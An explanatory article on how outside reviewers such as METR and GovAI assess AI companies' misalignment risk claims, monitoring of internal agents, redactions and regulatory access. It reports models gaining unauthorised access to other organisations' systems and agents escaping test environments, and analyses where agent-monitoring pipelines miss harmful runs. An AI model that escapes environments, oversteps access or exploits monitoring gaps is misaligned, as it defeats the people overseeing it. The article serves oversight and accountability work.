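In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, one section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Its main claims include these:

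- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If Anthropic has missed it, safeguards such as monitoring are still somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Outsiders can partly test the first claim by using the models. For the other two, they depend much more on Anthropic's account of its training and monitoring.

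In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and had no logs or interviews to compare it with. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

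The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A verdict based on models' limited capability holds only until the models improve, and the limit is hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tests to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also relied on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

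Anthropic withheld some of the internal report's examples from the public version, and these examples led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. Readers of the review learn that such a view is too favourable, but they can't judge by how much without seeing the examples.

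The public also wouldn't know if a company used its veto to block a critical review. The October review is good evidence that Anthropic did not suppress criticism on that occasion, but published reviews can't show how many others a company has blocked.

METR has described similar compromises in its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with four companies, which had a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. METR challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure standards for later assessments.

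### More access and more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in each category.

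METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

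METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Rather like the event numbers in the robot swarm, the table shows that something is missing without revealing its content.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a difficult question as well as its honesty, because they don't have the material they would need to form their own view. Trusting METR's honesty would be enough if the evidence pointed clearly in one direction.

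The wider access did let METR reach a more specific verdict. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk by automating research. That argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

In November, after seeing extensive internal data, METR went further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different models, so access is not the only difference between them. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had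 met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

### What the monitoring figures leave out

AI companies use agents for their own work, including safety research and the training of new models. At Anthropic and OpenAI, monitoring models read transcripts of what these agents did and flag suspicious ones. Later filters may discard some of the flagged transcripts, and people review the rest and decide how to respond.

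*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what the two companies disclose about this process. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about it. The monitoring figures come partly from synthetic attacks, transcripts a company writes to imitate harmful conduct.

| Company | What it publishes | What is missing |
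|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How often the monitoring model flags synthetic attacks | How often those attacks get past the later filters and reach a person |
| OpenAI | That the monitoring model flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently | How well it detects harmful conduct that employees overlook |

A figure like Anthropic's can't give the success rate of the whole process. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 harmful runs.

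| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the run | 80% | 800 |
| The monitoring model flags it | 95% | 760 |
| The later filters pass it to a person | 60% | 456 |
| The person escalates it | 75% | 342 |

Each percentage applies only to the runs that got through the stage before, so the overall rate is their product:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.75 ≈ 34%.

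A company could truthfully report that its monitoring model flags 95% of attacks even if the whole process catches only about a third. A reviewer who saw only the 95% figure would know only that the overall rate was between zero and 95%.

Comparisons between companies can also go wrong. Suppose a second company's monitoring model flags only 80% of attacks, but its filters pass on 90% of the flagged ones. If its other two stages perform the same as the first company's, it catches 43% of harmful runs. A reader who compared only the flagging rates would choose the worse process.

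Companies use the filters to reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. If agents complete a million harmless runs in a month and the monitoring model wrongly flags 1% of them, people have 10,000 extra transcripts to read. Stricter filters save more time but may discard more real attacks, so a flagging rate is of little use without the rate at which the filters discard real attacks.

OpenAI's figure has a different weakness, because employees may notice only obvious misconduct. Suppose they notice 20 of the 1,000 harmful runs, and the monitoring model flags all 20 but only 300 of the other 980. Its success rate is 100% on the cases employees found, but 32% across all 1,000. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample, a model that flags only 86% of harmful runs would have about a 5% chance of flagging all 20.

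GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, and the share of those that the person escalates. In the first example, these would be 80%, 57% and 75%, which again multiply to about 34%. GovAI also wants companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones and to report how long detection takes, since this kind of monitoring happens after the agent has acted.

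A company could monitor 99% of its agents' output and still miss the runs that matter most, because harmful runs may be concentrated where monitoring is weakest. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report includes an instance of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring.

### What each kind of access adds

METR has worked with several kinds of access. For a review in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could also send Anthropic written questions and interview its staff. In the June tests of Mythos 5, METR ran the model itself.

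| Access | What the reviewer can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the argument follows from the stated evidence | The company omits unfavourable evidence |
| Confidential documents | Whether the public version gives a fair picture | The company chooses or writes the documents |
| Staff interviews | Gaps and contradictions in the documents | Staff don't know the answer, or have a reason to hide it |
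| Direct tests | How the model behaves in the reviewer's own tests | The model behaves differently in the company's work |
| Access similar to an employee's | Records that the reviewer chooses | Records are missing, or the company limits access or redacts the findings |

These kinds of access don't replace one another. A direct test gives the reviewer evidence that the company didn't write, but it can't show whether the company monitored its agents last month. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that someone who tests only a model may also miss the effect of its harness, and that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

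A company gains a large advantage by choosing which records reviewers see. If 1% of its transcripts contain serious misconduct, reviewers who read 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the company selects the 300, it can ensure that the reviewers find none.

A random sample still has to come from a complete list, and even a company trying to disclose a problem may not have one. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

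Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but it has the same limitation as OpenAI's figure, because it tests the search only on cases someone had already found.

AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has proposed a common scale for the strength of these audits. The scale, set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), has four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A review that relies entirely on a company's own report could not meet the highest level, however careful the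 reviewers were. Stating the level beside the verdict would help readers judge how much to trust a finding of "low risk".

### The case against wider access

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence confidential because releasing it could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is strong for some material, such as a list of the attacks that a company's monitoring misses, which would be useful to anyone planning an attack. Giving more people access to internal systems also gives attackers more accounts to break into.

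The evidence about faster research is a harder case. Publishing it might help competitors speed up their own work, which would hurt Anthropic's business and would also reduce safety if faster progress leaves less time to manage the risks. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. Anthropic could do this because it controls the redaction categories, although METR's right to disclose important redactions makes it harder to do unnoticed.

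Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators the confidential evidence and let them publish their reasoning. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should also publish as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks the science is too unsettled for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's overall judgement, and that most company safety claims are too vague to verify. In her view, publishing the evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, bring in scientists with different incentives, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to companies.

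She accepts that some redactions are needed to protect intellectual property. Her argument is most persuasive where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the November assessment. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without making the evidence public, but outside scientists still could not test either evaluator's interpretation.

Wider access also doesn't make a reviewer independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

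METR published criticisms, and Anthropic still expanded its access after the critical review in May, which is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. But a reviewer that could lose its access still has a reason to be cautious, as auditors did when factories chose and paid them. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but bank examiners have legal authority and don't need the bank's permission to stay. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

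### Evidence the company does not control

An employee may know about records that a company never showed its reviewers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for certain safety staff to report serious dangers, and protects those who go to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. A whistleblower can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and often sees only part of what happened. But if a whistleblower names a missing log, an investigator can ask for it.

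Since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect, the Commission has been able to demand such records from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If the documents and information it requests are not enough to establish whether a provider has complied, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks on a European scale. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

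A provider that refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Unlike a voluntary review, these penalties give a company a reason to hand over unfavourable records. They work only if the company believes the Commission might discover an omission, so a whistleblower can make them more effective.

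The first test may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine the models a company sells but might have to rely on voluntary disclosure about what its agents do during research.
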